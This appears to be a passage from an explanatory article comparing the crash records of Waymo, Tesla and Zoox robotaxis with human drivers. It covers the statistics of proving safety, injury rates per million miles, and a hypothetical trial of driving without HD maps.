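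A single death raises the required distance from 272 million to about 431 million miles. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate only 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that every change to the software restarts the count, since even one new line of code could introduce a new kind of failure. But most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so a record from the old version is still some evidence about the new one. That evidence is weaker after a large change, such as removing the HD map.

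Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes far fewer miles if less severe crashes are counted too, because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates are involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet would need only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower.

### Waymo's crash record

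Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just under the 272 million from the formula. This doesn't show that Waymo's death rate is below the human one, because the formula requires a record without deaths and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. It combines them with serious injuries and says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. In addition, the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city surface streets.

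Waymo carried out the analysis itself, using crash reports that NHTSA requires from every operator:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted vehicles involved in crashes instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make it look nearly twice as bad as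 it is.

The researchers adjusted the injury comparison for the 32% of human injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They didn't adjust the other two rates, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall only to 90%.

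Vehicle age explains little of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The comparison with all human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. That is appropriate for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety today, but its advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller.

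Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, the kind that the RSS formula is about. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 48%. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car that keeps a safe distance can still get hit from behind, so the 88 crashes don't show that its cars follow too closely.

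The methods have passed peer review, and Waymo publishes the data behind each figure, so others can repeat the analysis. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers on the same city streets. It is weaker evidence for other conditions, because the human data for these cities include little or no snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

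### Tesla's robotaxis and Zoox

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. The company began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July, Elluswamy's team reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September, the total was nearly 2 million miles, or 3.2 million kilometres (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

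The most detailed count comes from Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* used NHTSA's reports to count 24 driverless crashes up to September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one crash put someone in hospital. Tesla's July statement is consistent with this count only if Tesla didn't consider the earlier crashes notable.

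The figures for Tesla's driverless cars don't support Motorhead's headline, which says the service became less safe. The cars had six to nine crashes in roughly their first 380,000 miles, or about one every 40,000 to 60,000 miles. They had 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million miles, or about one every 90,000 to 110,000. The number of crashes rose because the cars drove much further.

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. It reported that this was a higher crash rate than that of human drivers, based on Tesla's own figures. Such comparisons are unreliable because robotaxi operators have to report even minor contact, while human drivers don't report most minor damage to the police. For example, in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed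 each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

The record of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, shows that a raw crash count can mislead. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the four crashes during driverless operation happened at about 8 km/h or less. Both crashes with injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver in the car.

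Injury crashes would make a fairer comparison, but Tesla has had too few for a firm conclusion. If the hospital case was the only driverless injury crash in 2 million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Even the upper limit would be below the 3.25 that Waymo estimates for human drivers on the streets it serves in Austin, where Tesla also operates. With one more injury crash, the upper limit would be 3.6, and the difference would no longer be clear. We can learn almost nothing about serious injuries and deaths from 2 million miles, because human drivers would have had only about 0.4 such crashes in that distance.

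| Service | Driverless miles | Crashes | Compared with | Analysis by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 183 with injuries, about 3 of them serious or fatal | Human drivers in the same areas | Waymo, with public data |
| Tesla | Nearly 2 million, to September 2026 | 24 of any severity | No matched human rate | Motorhead, from NHTSA reports |

Zoox also runs driverless cars and reports its crashes to NHTSA. Motorhead counts more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox together since 2021. Calculating Zoox's crash rate would require a separate total for Zoox and its mileage.

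### What the records can't separate

Waymo's safety record is far stronger than Tesla's. Waymo uses an HD map and explicit objects, but the services also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the map or the objects explain the difference.

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's network drives from camera video. If lidar would have prevented a crash, we can't tell from that crash whether the software needed an object list. The streets the cars drive on also differ. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles where it drives in San Francisco and 1.95 where it drives in Phoenix. The same driver could therefore have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A fleet that stays on slow streets may also have many minor crashes but few injuries.

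The role of remote staff also differs between companies. Waymo's cars can request information from a person, but the software continues to drive. At Tesla, a remote operator can take control. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the company started removing safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. These crashes count against the service, although the network wasn't driving. The reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no crashes with a remote operator driving.

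Fleet size affects how quickly a company learns from failures. NHTSA estimates that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis in October 2026, while Waymo's freeway recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has also found and fixed problems over many more driverless miles, so its current crash rate partly reflects that experience.

A controlled trial could isolate the map's effect on safety. Waymo could randomly assign half its fleet to software trained to drive without an HD map, and keep the sensors, streets and remote staff the same for both halves. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each group would need to drive about 28 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so the trial would take just over three months. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 500 million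 miles per group, or five years at that pace.

If removing the map doubled the rate, the shorter trial would cause about 19 extra injury crashes. A company could reasonably refuse to run it with passengers and no driver. Safety drivers would prevent many of those crashes, but they would also hide part of the difference the trial is meant to measure.
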